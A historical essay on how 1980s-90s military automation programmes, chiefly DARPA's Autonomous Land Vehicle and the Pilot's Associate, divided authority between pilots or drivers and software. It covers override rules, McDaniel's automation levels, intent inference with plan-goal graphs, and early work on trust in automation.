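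The day after the November demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's work but called the program "too much demo-driven." He thought the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a show. DARPA dropped the milestones and told Martin Marietta to maintain the vehicle as a test bed for researchers.

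Few researchers came, and most of those wanted to collect sensor images to take home. The test bed alone would cost $3 to $4 million a year, and the Army had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, making it an easy target. DARPA canceled the program in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency. At a reunion in 2010, Kelly told FlightGlobal that "almost everything around today" in the field had originated with the vehicle. He was not a neutral judge, and Navlab, which outlived the vehicle, has a good claim to some of the credit.

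### The Army's remote drivers

Meanwhile, the Army was planning vehicles that a soldier would drive remotely, and these plans covered the human role in much more detail. Leighty and Lane describe a command center inside a crewed combat vehicle, where the driver would have stereo pictures, side and rear camera views, a terrain map and sound from microphones on the robot. The robot could follow roads using DARPA's software, and the driver would take over on rough ground or in difficult maneuvers.

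Leighty and Lane also wanted "manual override of vision control" for obstacles that the image processor might not be able to handle. A few months earlier, "vision override" had meant switching automatically from the camera to a map. The manual override would let a driver replace the machine's decision, not just cancel it, by steering around the obstacle and then handing control back. Its stated purpose was to keep the robot moving, and the paper does not discuss a driver overruling the robot to prevent it from doing something dangerous.

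The Army also assumed that one driver could divide attention among several vehicles. For 1988 it planned a system in which the driver would draw a path on the screen with a light pen and the robot would follow it. By 1989 or 1990, one driver and one mission specialist were to operate a whole platoon of robots, in attack and defense, at up to 10 kilometers an hour. Leighty and Lane give no evidence that two people could do this. If a driver had four robots and looked at each for five seconds in turn, each robot would go unwatched for fifteen seconds at a time and could travel 42 meters before the driver looked at it again.

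Early remote driving used one driver per vehicle. In May 1988 the Marine Corps began demonstrating a remotely driven truck. Gage writes that its driver wore a stereo display that followed head movements, heard sound in both ears, and used the same controls as in the ordinary truck. In a 1992 exercise with a later vehicle, soldiers and marines could drive faster and on steeper slopes when they had stereo vision and symbols showing how far the vehicle was tilting. A driver's ability to intervene therefore depended partly on the display, the part of the Autonomous Land Vehicle's human interface that its builders left almost blank.

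All these arrangements needed a working connection. The Marine Corps truck used a fiber-optic cable up to 30 kilometers long. Leighty and Lane called communications "the weak link" in a supervised robot and warned that little work was going into radio links that could resist jamming and reach behind hills. They did not say what a robot should do if it lost contact with its driver.

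## The Pilot's Associate: who decides and who can overrule

Unlike the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which could run its demonstrations with a test conductor and a stop switch, the Pilot's Associate would share a cockpit with its user. Its builders therefore had to divide the pilot's job between the pilot and the software. The contract's loosely worded statement of work was little help because it did not define tasks by function or performance.

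The document set no accuracy requirement for the tactical advice, such as being right nine times in ten, and did not give the pilot a single switch to cancel any action. Without an accuracy figure, nobody had an agreed standard for judging whether the advice was reliable enough, or whether a pilot trusted it too much or too little.

To fill the gap, the Air Force convened an operational task force of experienced flight crews and engineers, along with a board of artificial intelligence researchers, and had early prototypes built that the teams could steadily improve. Carl Lizza and Douglas Rouse of the Air Force and two colleagues from Search Technology, a Georgia company, describe the program in a paper in *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), Wright Laboratory's proceedings of a workshop that the American, British and German air forces held in Ingolstadt in September 1990. They explain that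 designers routinely asked the task force's aviators what the associate should do and how. They expected the answers to make the software predictable, and they thought pilots would come to trust software they could predict.

Pilots are good judges of what other pilots will accept, but their acceptance doesn't show that the software deserves it. The crews also couldn't try out the division of authority at combat speed, because the software was about six times too slow in March 1988 and was still that slow when the program's first phase ended. Lizza and colleagues left it to real-time tests in the second phase, which began in early 1990, to show whether pilots and software could work as a team.

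The parts of the software could also produce conflicting recommendations. Lizza and colleagues, whose description follows the Lockheed version, include an executive program to coordinate the five expert systems. If the tactics planner recommended a hard turn to escape a missile and the mission planner recommended saving fuel, the software had to resolve the conflict before the pilot saw any advice. But one of the workshop's discussion teams thought the separate executive had been "quietly dropped," so it is unclear which part could overrule the others by then.

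### "The pilot is in charge"

The program's rules on authority appear in a set of "Principles of Interaction" that J. M. Hammer of Search Technology wrote up in an unpublished paper in April 1990, about four years after work on the software began. Lizza and colleagues give six examples, summarized below.

1. The pilot is in charge.
2. The pilot can approve or reject a plan explicitly, before the mission, or implicitly by acting. The pilot can also ignore it, "with predictable results."
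3. Controlling the associate must take less effort than the associate saves.
4. The associate must behave predictably.
5. The associate monitors the pilot, and the pilot does not have to monitor the associate.
6. The associate must notify the pilot of key events, which the pilot defines.

Suppose the associate proposes a detour to the right around an enemy radar. The pilot can accept by pressing a button, by having approved all short detours before takeoff, or by starting to turn right. To recognize the turn as an acceptance, the software needs intent inference, which means working out what the pilot is trying to do without being told. A pilot who turned right to look at something on the ground could accept the detour by accident.

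It is harder to interpret a pilot ignoring a plan. The designers could let an ignored detour lapse but have an ignored missile warning trigger the flares. The pilot can predict both results if he remembers which plans lapse and which take effect. The principle therefore relies on the pilot's memory as well as on the software, and it applies most often when the pilot is too busy to answer.

The six examples cover rejecting a plan but not cancelling an action that has already begun. Andes and Rouse (1992), who also worked at Search Technology, studied adaptive aiding, in which the amount of help changes with the situation. Drawing on earlier experiments, their *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems* suggests that the software may take tasks from an overloaded user on its own initiative, but that only the user should take them back. This prevents the two from passing a task back and forth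 like a "hot potato," and may help users feel in charge. It works for flying a route, which the pilot can resume at any point, but not for releasing a flare, which cannot be undone.

French designers gave the machine less authority. At the same workshop, René Amalberti and Gilles Champigneux described the Electronic Copilot planned by the aircraft maker Dassault. They wanted it only to propose decisions or present relevant information, and the pilot would be free to accept its proposals or not. This rule is easier to remember than the American one, but it offers less help to a pilot who has no time to read a proposal.

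### Permission before takeoff

The Pilot's Associate relied heavily on deciding in advance who had authority. Before a flight, a pilot could use a program called the Mission Support Tool to set whether the pilot or the associate would do each task at each stage of the mission. Lizza and colleagues compared this division of tasks to the understanding between a pilot and a human in the back seat. The two people start from the flight manual and, over several flights, work out an unwritten "contract" about who does what and when. The tool would put some of that contract into the software.

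It was less clear who would set the terms of the contract. Lizza and colleagues wanted individual pilots to be able to tailor the software, but they thought squadrons or flights were more likely to do so, which meant a pilot could fly an aircraft with permissions that someone else had set. They admitted that schedule and cost were influencing the decision more than any design philosophy.

The associate would also take over tasks according to the pilot's workload, within the limits of its permissions. Lizza and colleagues acknowledged that the pilot might not know who was responsible for what at a given moment. They asked whether this confusion was tolerable and hoped that the Mission Support Tool, the principles and later testing would resolve it.

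Terry Emerson and John Reising, who worked on cockpit design at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, were willing to interpret permission more broadly. In their workshop contribution, they imagine an enemy firing several missiles at once. The pilot sees one and turns violently to avoid it, which takes all of the pilot's attention. The electronic crewmember, their term for this kind of software, uses electronic jamming, flares and chaff (metallic strips that confuse radar) against the others "without waiting for permission." Emerson and Reising considered the permission implied because the pilot had accepted the mission's objectives and general rules of operation.

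Accepting a mission is a much vaguer form of permission than setting a switch for decoys, though few pilots would object to this use of them. If a pilot has never thought about whether the software should release decoys, the permission comes from the designer's guess about what any sensible pilot would want. That guess could be wrong if, for example, the aircraft was hiding and a bright flare would reveal its position.

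At the previous workshop, in 1988, R. D. Krobusek, R. M. Boys and K. D. Palko had proposed a way to organize such permissions. They defined "levels of autonomy" as a small set of configurations, each specifying how much the software would do on its own in every subfunction. The pilot would set the level during mission planning, in anticipation of some contingency, or in flight as needed.

A configuration for crossing a defended border might let the software release decoys by itself and recommend turns, but leave the choice of target entirely to the pilot. Another, for the flight home, might let the software manage fuel but require the pilot's approval for everything else. Setting permissions separately for each task avoids the problem that Johnson and colleagues later found with rating a whole system at one step of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. However, a single selection would change many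 permissions at once, and the pilot would have to remember all of them.

### Eleven ways to release a flare

McDaniel's *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, a paper of about 1988 from a medical research laboratory at Wright-Patterson, gives a finer scale that shows what each of those permissions could mean. McDaniel did not write it for the Pilot's Associate or any other program. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and describes how an automated function interacts with its operator. For an aircraft whose sensors have just detected a heat-seeking missile, the levels are roughly as follows.

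| Level | McDaniel's name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The pilot releases each flare |
| 1 | Operator amplification | The pilot presses once, and the system releases a timed burst |
| 2 | Operator aiding | The system recommends flares, and the pilot releases them |
| 3 | Reprogrammable | The system releases flares, and the pilot can halt it, change the pattern and restart it |
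| 4 | Informed | The system waits for the pilot to enter something it needs, such as the type of missile |
| 5 | Optional path | The system offers flares, a turn or both, and waits for the pilot to choose |
| 6 | Consent | The system proposes flares and waits for a "go" |
| 7 | Optional consent | The system announces flares and releases them after a fixed delay unless the pilot overrides it |
| 8 | Adjustable | The system releases flares, and the pilot can change the rate without interrupting it |
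| 9 | Monitored | The system releases flares, and the pilot can stop and restart it but not change the pattern |
| 10 | Total | The system releases flares without needing the pilot's attention |

McDaniel intended higher levels to delegate more authority to the system and demand less effort from the pilot, but the levels for flares don't consistently follow this order. At level 3, the system acts unless the pilot interrupts, while at levels 4, 5 and 6 it waits for the pilot to respond. A pilot who moved from level 3 to level 6 would therefore have to give permission more often.

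McDaniel's highest level also leaves the human more control than Sheridan and Verplank's level 10, at which the computer ignores the human. The pilot can still disable the function, although a pilot who isn't watching it may have no reason to do so until it has released the flares.

False alarms change which level looks best. If the sensor mistakes sunlight for a missile, a pilot at level 6 is briefly distracted but keeps the flares. At level 10 the pilot is not distracted but may run out of flares before a real missile arrives. The right setting depends on how often the sensor is wrong, and the statement of work did not specify figures of that kind.

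### Rules for taking control back

McDaniel also proposed sixteen rules for automating fighter cockpits, which were much firmer about override than the Principles of Interaction. The pilot "shall" be able to override, disable or disconnect automated functions. Any manual override must be continuously available, and the pilot must be able to override a critical function with a single control action. The system must then hold a safe or neutral state until the pilot has taken over. McDaniel based this on federal aviation regulations, which made the pilot in command the final authority on operating the aircraft, so the pilot could take back any authority given to the software.

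The rules required a critical automated function to have a manual backup, redundant automation, or both. McDaniel's example was the space shuttle, which was too unstable for anyone to fly by purely manual control. NASA gave it four primary flight computers that checked each other's results, and a fifth with software written by different programmers. The rules therefore allowed other machines to override a faulty one where a person could not take over.

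McDaniel had reason to be careful about backups. The manual system on one type of aircraft, which the paper does not name, was so hard to fly that pilots had lost planes while practicing with it. A B-1A bomber crashed because its pilot forgot that the system that shifted fuel to balance the aircraft was in manual mode. When the wings moved forward, the center of gravity was too far back, and the aircraft stalled. One crew member died. The designers of the Pilot's Associate worried about this kind of confusion over responsibilities, in which a pilot had full authority over the fuel and did not realize it.

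McDaniel's rule for weapons is that the pilot must at least give "informed consent to enable an otherwise automated process." The rule doesn't specify how long before firing the pilot may consent. A pilot who switched on an automatic weapon before crossing the border would arguably satisfy it, but McDaniel concludes that nobody can delegate the authority to use lethal weapons to automation. If prearranged authority counts as consent, the rule contradicts this conclusion. Flares are a simpler case, because they are not lethal and the rule does not cover them.

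McDaniel's rule requires the system to query a pilot who may have passed out, and lets it take over only if there is no response. Lizza and colleagues imagined an associate that could do much more than level the wings, keeping the aircraft safely in the mission until the pilot recovered. They recognized that this capability might make the aircraft autonomous. Under McDaniel's rule, a few seconds of silence would be enough to hand over control, so the designers would have to choose a wait that gave a busy pilot time to answer but still let the system act in time to save an unconscious one.

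### Five designers, 42 events

McDaniel's rules apply to any fighter, but they do not determine which tasks the software should help with. Andes and Rouse studied how designers choose those tasks. They divided a seven-page story about a future fighter attacking aircraft beyond visual range into 42 events. In one, data on approaching enemies arrives by a secure link, and the pilot has to identify and assign targets while keeping formation.

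For each event, the designers specified which tasks to aid, why, and when the aid should start. They also chose whether the software would take over a task completely, share it with the pilot, or make it easier for the pilot to do, perhaps by simplifying a display. They then rated how much the pilot needed to know about when to use the aid, how it worked and what its normal output looked like. Five people took part, three alone and two as a team that included a former Air Force pilot. The work took an average of five and a half hours.

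Each designer was quite consistent across events, but the designers disagreed with one another. One chose no aid in 5 percent of cases and another in 43 percent. Two of the four sets of specifications depended mainly on the pilot's state, such as a rising workload, while the other two depended mainly on the task and how practical it would be to automate.

With so few participants, we can't generalize much from the percentages to other designers. But they show that designers using the same method can produce neat but different specifications, so whether the software steps in to help a pilot may depend on who designed it. The ratings of what the pilot needs to know are useful here, because a pilot who knows when an aid will start can at least prepare for it.

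Andes and Rouse did not think more experiments could settle every case, because the situations were so complex that gathering all the relevant data was "at least impractical, and possibly unimaginable." They therefore asked their designers to consider how reliably an aid would behave in novel situations. They also suggested that an aid that saves a pilot's life through unpredictable behavior "may be worth the interaction risk." A pilot about to hit the ground would probably accept that risk, but their suggestion conflicts with the principle that the Pilot's Associate must be predictable.

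### When the situation was not on the list

Prearranged authority depends on pilots being able to foresee most of what will happen. Amalberti and Champigneux had evidence on this from four years of field studies with French pilots on fast, low-level missions. The pilots spent 50 to 65 minutes preparing for flights of 45 to 60 minutes, yet none carried out the plan exactly as prepared. They deviated in route, timing or altitude even when nothing had gone wrong, and the less experienced pilots deviated more.

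A changed route would not necessarily invalidate a permission to release flares, but it could if the permission were tied to a place or a stage of the mission, such as "release decoys only after crossing the border." The software would have to detect the change of plan itself, because the pilot could not use the Mission Support Tool to enter it in the middle of a turn.

The French studies also include a case in which pilots had to overrule a machine. Just before the target, a radar threat made all of them leave their planned route. The guidance system kept showing the direct heading to the target, without regard to tactics. Novices followed it, while experts ignored it for 10 to 30 seconds as they returned to the approach they had planned. Both groups were free to override the guidance, but this was not much use to the novices because, unlike the experts, they had no alternative ready.

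A pilot may also have too little time to intervene. McDaniel estimated that a pilot who continuously watches an automated function can intervene in about one second. A pilot who is doing something else needs several seconds, because they must first notice the fault and work out what has happened. Suppose a missile warning leaves three seconds in which flares would still be useful. A busy pilot who takes four seconds to respond would be too late.

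At level 6, where the system waits for consent, an attentive pilot approves the flares after one second. The busy pilot approves them a second too late. At level 7, a two-second delay gets the flares out in time for both pilots, but only the attentive one can cancel. In general, if *R* is the pilot's reaction time, *D* the delay before the system acts, and *T* the time in which acting is still useful, then a veto works only if

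*R* ≤ *D* ≤ *T*

The flares are useful only if the delay before their release is at most three seconds. An attentive pilot needs at least one second to stop them, so any delay between one and three seconds works. A busy pilot needs at least four seconds, so no setting provides both useful flares and a real chance to stop them, and the only decision that pilot can effectively make is the one before takeoff.

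The pilot could avoid this by watching the system all the time, but as McDaniel points out, automation that needs constant watching does not free the pilot's attention for other tasks. Constant watching would also break the principle that the pilot does not monitor the associate.

One discussion team at the workshop reported that nobody had addressed levels of authority "with any success so far." The team wrote that aircrew naturally feared losing control, but that "we cannot expect the pilot to be in control in all circumstances." It considered this as much a policy question as a research one. The pilot could still be in charge, in the sense of having set the terms under which the software acted, even if the software then did something the pilot had no time to prevent.

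Later designers tried to make those terms more exact. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) distinguishes seven kinds of authority that a supervisor can give a subordinate, from full control to none. Under one, the subordinate acts until the supervisor steps in. Miller warns that people may not be able to step in soon enough, and that intervening may make the system unstable. Miller also separates authority over a task from authority over resources, so a pilot could let the software release flares freely, but only up to a third of the supply. This would limit the harm from a mistake even if the pilot never noticed it.

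Robert Taylor, a British researcher who had been at Ingolstadt, helped develop a scheme that built such limits into the permission itself. He, Brown and Dickson presented it in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* in 2002. The scheme has six levels, from the pilot doing everything to the computer acting automatically. The pilot agrees to "contracts" that set the level for each task and the conditions for changing it. In their example, the computer releases chaff automatically. If less than 30 percent of the chaff remains, the contract can lower the level so that the pilot may revoke each release, receives only advice, or does the job alone.

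The pilot can inspect the contract's terms in advance, a clear improvement on implied permission. But an aircraft is likely to run short of chaff late in a fight, with missiles still coming. Under the contract, the decision would then return to the pilot when there was least time to make it.

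## The Pilot's Associate: inferring intent and explaining advice

Suppose the Pilot's Associate recommends a hard turn and gives its reasons in twenty words. A pilot who reads four words a second needs five seconds to read them, but the flares in the earlier missile example were useful for only three seconds. Typing a question or an order would take longer and occupy a hand needed on the stick or throttle. Human crews avoid some of this reading and typing by watching each other. One discussion team at the Ingolstadt workshop observed, in Wright Laboratory's proceedings, that "a glance is a high bandwidth channel" that a pilot and a computer did not share.

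The designers had the software infer the pilot's intent from the controls and choose the displays to match. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) describes an associate that would make recommendations in air combat without stopping to quiz the pilot. Lizza and colleagues thought software that the pilot constantly had to inform would be "the antithesis of an associate." They also wanted the associate to stay quiet when talking would distract the pilot. Pilots told them they had ordered weak backseaters to go "cold mike," meaning to keep working but stop talking.

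### Working backward from the controls

The pilot-vehicle interface was the expert system that inferred the pilot's intent. In *Pilot's Associate*, Banks and Lizza (1991) call it the "critical connection" between the pilot and the rest of the associate. In *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, McCoy and Boys describe the version that McDonnell Aircraft was designing with Texas Instruments.

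The pilot could give this interface a simple command by pressing a switch, or a compound one such as "fence check," which the software would break down into a sequence of tasks. The software would infer everything else from what the pilot did with the stick, throttle, touch panel, helmet sight and voice system. McCoy and Boys also assumed other equipment would track the pilot's gaze and detect a heavy workload.

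They planned to infer the pilot's intent by running a human performance model in reverse. Designers normally use such a model to predict how busy a pilot will be in a proposed cockpit. The model starts with a situation, ranks the demands on the pilot, picks a procedure to meet the most pressing ones and predicts the pilot's actions. The interface would start with an action and work back through the procedure and its purpose to the situation that had probably prompted it. It could then check the result against reports from the other expert systems. If it inferred that the pilot was evading a missile that no sensor had detected, either the inference or the sensor data was wrong.

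The model would also predict what the pilot would do next. An action that matched the prediction would strengthen the inference. One that didn't match could mean several things:

- The software has inferred the wrong procedure.
- The pilot has started a second procedure alongside the first.
- The pilot has skipped a step, which the software can perform or point out, depending on its authority.
- The pilot has made an error and needs a warning.
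- The pilot is unaware of something important.

If the software treats a change of plan as an error, it gives the pilot a false warning, and if it treats an error as a change of plan, it adjusts the displays to suit the mistake. McCoy and Boys suggested using the stage of the mission, the pilot's recent tasks and the current threats to tell these cases apart. They had only just finished analyzing the pilot's tasks and did not give rules for making the distinction.

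### The plan-goal graph

Search Technology built its interface around a plan-goal graph, a diagram with the pilot's actions at the bottom, the plans that could explain them in the middle, and the goals of those plans at the top. For example, raising the landing gear is an action, breaking off a landing to circle around and try again is a plan, and landing safely is a goal.

*Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems* (Rouse and Hammer, 1990) describes the links in the graph. An interpretation link joins an action to a plan that could explain it, and includes a rule for when the explanation applies. An exclusion link prevents two incompatible plans from being active at the same time. An information link joins a plan to whatever the pilot needs to see while carrying it out.

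When the pilot acts, the software searches upward from that action. It tests the rule on each link and climbs to any plan or goal whose rule is satisfied, until it reaches one that is already active. The software then treats the action as part of what the pilot was already doing. If no plan explains the action, a separate error monitor handles it.

Knowing when to remove a plan is harder, because pilots do not announce that they have given up on one. When a new plan becomes active, the exclusion links remove any plan that conflicts with it. But a pilot may stop working on a plan without starting a conflicting one, so the software also needs to detect when the pilot has neglected a plan.

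### A landing, step by step

The following sequence combines several cases from Rouse and Hammer's discussion of landing gear.

1. A pilot returning to base lowers the gear at 1,500 feet while descending slowly. A rule accepts this as a normal landing if the aircraft is below 2,000 feet and not descending too fast. The plan becomes active, and the interface displays a map of the airport and its radio frequencies.
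2. One wheel fails to lock, and the pilot raises the gear. The graph contains four explanations: a climb after takeoff, a second try at landing, a landing with the gear up, and a "gear cycle," in which the pilot retracts the gear and lowers it again to make it lock. The aircraft has not just taken off and is not climbing away over the runway, and a gear-up landing makes sense only after several failed attempts. The software selects the gear cycle.
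3. The pilot lowers the gear again. If the wheel locks, this was part of a normal landing, and if it doesn't, the gear cycle continues. But the gear takes a few seconds to move, so the software has to interpret the action before it can have the evidence. Rouse and Hammer suggest treating every lowering of the gear as some kind of landing.

Now suppose the runway is on a plateau. The pilot lowers the gear 600 feet above the runway while the aircraft is over a valley floor 2,500 feet lower than the runway. The rule uses height above the ground directly below the aircraft, which is 3,100 feet, and so rejects a normal landing. Unless another plan fits, the action goes to the error monitor, and the pilot may get a warning during a sound approach.

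Raising the limit to 3,500 feet would fix this landing, but at most other airports the rule would then accept a pilot lowering the gear much too early. Rouse and Hammer recommend a different measurement, such as distance from the runway.

They also warn against using engine damage to detect low-thrust landings, in which the pilot approaches faster and lowers the gear late. Engine damage helps a planner decide what the pilot should do, but intent inference has to describe what the pilot is doing. A pilot with healthy engines may be practicing a low-thrust landing, so the detection rule should check how much thrust the pilot is using.

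### Reasons in the air and on the ground

Once the software had inferred the pilot's plan, it looked up what the pilot needed to see. Search Technology's interface held more than 500 of these information requirements, each with five to ten settings. A separate set of small programs responded to events such as an engine stall, whatever the pilot's plan. These programs were easy to correct because they were rarely longer than fifty lines and looked like tables.

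The pilot therefore got information and advice, mostly without reasons. The associate could propose a plan by name, announce a task it had taken over or change the range of a map. Rouse and Hammer describe no command for asking why. A well-chosen display could partly explain the advice, since a recommended turn makes sense if the map shows a missile approaching. But the display would not show the software's reasoning, so a pilot could see the missile without knowing that the software had inferred the wrong plan.

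In a paper in Wright Laboratory's proceedings, Keith Levi and four colleagues proposed giving pilots fuller explanations during training on the ground. When a missile site's radar tracks an aircraft, one defense is to fly roughly at right angles to the radar, which makes it harder for some radars to tell the aircraft apart from the ground. In their example, a heading within 7.5 degrees of a right angle counts as safe. In flight, the associate might give a novice pilot only the heading. A training system could also explain why the associate recommends that heading and why it should work.

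The training system would need knowledge that the flight software would not need. A program can recommend the turn with only a rule for when to make it and a way to calculate the heading. Levi and colleagues were building a program that learned such rules from examples, which required them to write down the general knowledge of tactics behind the rules. They expected the same knowledge to be useful for teaching pilots.

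Engineers needed explanations to find faults. If a pilot objected to a display, an engineer could trace it to the information requirement that had produced it, then to the plan that required that information, and then through each rule between that plan and the pilot's original action. The engineer asked at each step whether the pilot agreed, until they found the faulty step. This took time and access to the software's internal records, neither of which a pilot has in combat.

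This trace, like the list of rules in the earlier aircraft carrier example, could not justify the rules themselves. Rouse and Hammer report that engineers often did not write down pilots' comments late in development, so the corrected rule was the only permanent result. They thought the comments had little value by comparison. But anyone who later wanted to know whether a rule still made sense with a new weapon would have had to ask the pilots again.

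### Probing the interface for its limits

NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored Rouse and Hammer's study because any model of an aircraft or a pilot leaves something out. For example, if the software has no model of the circuit behind the gear light, it will "confidently" conclude that the gear has not locked when only the circuit has failed. Rouse and Hammer identified ten types of limit, four in the model itself and six in its inputs and outputs. The last column shows the number of problems of each type they found when testing Search Technology's interface.

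| Type of limit | Example | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete model | Leaves out the gear-light circuit | 2 |
| Inaccurate model | Predicts the gear's movement only roughly, ignoring its inertia | 1 |
| Incompatible model | Describes the gear's energy correctly, but in a form that is no help in controlling it | 3 |
| Incorrect model | Treats the gear as a simple pendulum | 3 |
| Unanticipated input | A speed outside the expected range | 0 |
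| Missing input | The positions of friendly aircraft | 6 |
| Irrelevant input | A measurement with no bearing on the task | 0 |
| Unanticipated output | A command that the aircraft cannot carry out | 1 |
| Missing output | A label for a newly detected missile site | 2 |
| Unneeded output | A control signal that has no effect | 0 |

They found 22 problems in all. The four that fit none of the ten types were a programming bug, an inconsistency and two display changes that a pilot would understand with more training.

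The only test subject was a retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 hours in military aircraft who already knew the associate and the mission well. He sat in a simulator and watched a 37-minute recording of four fighters escorting eight F-15E fighter-bombers to an enemy airbase. He could not fly the aircraft because the associate ran several times slower than real time and the engineers had to replay its messages at the proper speed. He pointed out anything wrong with the displays, and the experimenter asked about choices that looked doubtful.

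Rouse and Hammer had planned a stricter test. A pilot's agreement with a display only weakly supports the software, because the pilot may have missed a fault. They therefore also wanted to suggest displays that the software's rules counted against, since a pilot's rejection of one would be stronger evidence that the rules were right. But the experimenter found it difficult to invent such questions during the replay.

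The 22 problems averaged one every 100 seconds. Most came from something the designers had left out, and only one from a badly chosen number, which let symbols run partly off the edge of the screen. The most worrying involved an enemy missile that homed on the fighter's radar. The map zoomed in to show the threat, and the pilot lost sight of his own missile, which still needed that radar for guidance. He had to follow both missiles because he could defeat the enemy's by turning the radar off, but only once his own could guide itself. The software had treated attack and defense as separate concerns.

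The pilot also objected to several messages. The associate announced routine tasks it had taken over, such as tuning a radio channel to a particular frequency. He did not want to hear about actions arranged before the flight. A useful message would have been "going AWACS," which named the radar aircraft on the other end and left out the frequency. The associate also failed to identify the formation he and his wingman were already in, and proposed an "LO-cell-formation," a name he did not recognize. The engineers had carefully designed the decision to take over a task, but had not treated announcing it as a decision.

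His preference for silence suits a pilot who remembers what the software is allowed to do, but one who has forgotten may need the announcement. A test with an expert who knew the system very well was unlikely to reveal that need.

The study is also weak evidence about the accuracy of intent inference. The pilot who made the comments had not flown the recorded mission. The person who flew it was not an expert, and had selected some displays only to demonstrate them. The associate's planners were also running, and could supply the right plan even when intent inference failed, which would hide the failure. Rouse and Hammer did not count the correct decisions, so the 22 problems do not give an error rate. They do show what the designers had overlooked. Such omissions are harder to find by inspecting the software, because a check for contradictory rules cannot detect a missing one.

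### Reported results and lessons

When Lizza and colleagues described the program in 1990, they supported it with demonstrations, preliminary studies and pilots' opinions, but had no experimental validation. They thought its most promising uses included working out how a failure would affect the mission, replanning routes and helping aircraft regroup quickly. A British Tornado pilot who had come to the workshop as a skeptic said at the end that an electronic crewmember could save his life by guiding him home when he was low on fuel.

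Lizza and colleagues also expected pilots to be less forgiving of the associate's mistakes than of a human's, even if they understood its limitations. In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, Funk and Miller (2001) argued that pilots might not trust even an associate that never made a mistake. They had worked on associate systems and thought the Pilot's Associate had been somewhat too autonomous. They compared it to a "strong but silent" crew member, a type known to cause trouble in human crews.

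They illustrate this with a car's navigation system. A driver mentions needing milk and decides to stop at a shop. The system then tells the driver to turn right. It may have correctly inferred the new destination, but unless it indicates this, the driver cannot tell whether the turn leads to the shop.

Funk and Miller describe a three-way tradeoff. For a system to adapt to changing circumstances, either the user must adjust it, which takes work, or it must adjust itself, which makes it less predictable. They recommend letting users see and correct the inferred intent, as the Army's later helicopter associate did. The pilot then has to do a little of the work that inference was supposed to save, and has to monitor the associate, contrary to the Principles of Interaction. But glancing at a short label and occasionally correcting it takes much less effort than typing orders.

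### Can designers list a pilot's goals?

A plan-goal graph can recognize only what its designers have put into it. This limitation is reasonable where pilots follow well-rehearsed procedures, and Miller and Hannen (1999) argue in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* that Army helicopter crews generally do. It is a greater problem in air combat, where competition constantly produces new tactics, as Amalberti and Champigneux pointed out in their contribution to Wright Laboratory's proceedings. For fights among several aircraft, they had to develop expertise without collecting rules from human experts. Lizza and colleagues wanted the associate to leave pilots free to innovate, but the graph will not contain a maneuver that a pilot has just invented.

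McCoy and Boys suggested expressing the software's confidence in an inferred procedure as a probability, though they gave no formula. The standard one is Bayes' rule. If the pilot takes action *a*, the probability that the pilot is following plan *i* is

P(*i* | *a*) = P(*a* | *i*) P(*i*) / Σ P(*a* | *j*) P(*j*)

where the sum covers every plan *j* on the list. Suppose the list has two plans, which are equally likely beforehand. The pilot does something that would happen 2 percent of the time under the first plan and 0.1 percent of the time under the second. The formula gives the first plan a probability of 95 percent. Both plans are poor explanations, and the pilot may be doing something else entirely, but the formula divides all the probability between the plans it has.

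Designers could add an "unknown" plan, but they would have to estimate how often pilots do things that nobody has foreseen. Search Technology's rules avoided this problem because they could leave an action unexplained. But the unexplained action then went to the error monitor, so a pilot's new idea could look like a mistake.

General goals are easier to list than plans. McCoy and Boys included goals such as delivering weapons and keeping to a safe flight path, which apply to many missions but are too broad to determine which map a pilot needs. Specific plans are far more numerous. Rouse and Hammer came up with nine complications for the landing gear alone, including a pilot who lowers it early because the hydraulics are failing and one who lands on a highway the software has no record of. Even listed plans can look identical. A pilot raises the gear the same way for a normal climb and a noise-reducing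 one, and Rouse and Hammer knew of no way to tell the two apart at that moment.

Pilots also pursue several goals at once, and one of the Ingolstadt discussion teams said that designers did not know how to handle this. A pilot may turn both to avoid a missile and to get closer to the next target, so software that stops at the first adequate explanation for the turn would show the missile but not the target.

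*Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023) addresses the same problem for helicopter crews who work with unmanned aircraft. It warns that an assistant that depends on a predefined plan may be unable to help once the situation changes. The proposed system would compose possible plans from a general description of the domain and use them to infer the pilot's intent. Designers would no longer have to write out every plan, but they would still have to describe the actions available to the pilot and what each could achieve.

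## How trust in automation came to be measured

The designers of the Pilot's Associate expected pilots to trust software they could predict, but in 1990 they had little evidence either way beyond demonstrations and pilots' opinions. Cockpit designers and military officers continued to discuss trust at a series of workshops, while psychologists measured it in the laboratory, mostly with a simulated pasteurization plant.

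### From the pilot's trust to the commander's

In April 1987, US Air Force representatives gave a paper in London, and again in Swansea, about sharing work between a pilot and an "electronic crewmember." Both audiences asked whether the pilot was always in charge, whether the pilot and the software really made a team, and why anyone needed a pilot at all. These questions led to the workshops, according to Wright Laboratory in the proceedings of the 1994 workshop, which it edited with Britain's Defence Research Agency.

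The 1988 workshop had the subtitle "Can They Work Together?" and the question for the 1990 meeting in Ingolstadt was "Is the Team Maturing?" After a four-year gap, which the organizers blamed on the upheavals at the end of the Cold War, they invited up to 60 people to Cambridge, England, in September 1994 for a meeting on the question "Can We Trust the Team?"

The organizers also wanted to know how much confidence "higher authorities" above the pilot should have in what the pilot and the software did together. Group Captain G. A. Miller of the British Ministry of Defence, who gave the keynote, had been in that position as commander of a Tornado squadron. He had let his crews fly low through bad weather on terrain-following radar because the pilot could watch the radar and override it. His trust, he said, "was earned by the combination of man and machine", and he would not have trusted the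 electronics alone.

Trust of this kind depends on how the pilot behaves. If pilots trust the radar so much that they stop watching it, their commander is relying on a check they no longer make. Group Captain Miller worried that young pilots had learned to consider automatic systems more reliable than their own judgment, and were unsure how they would react to something unexpected.

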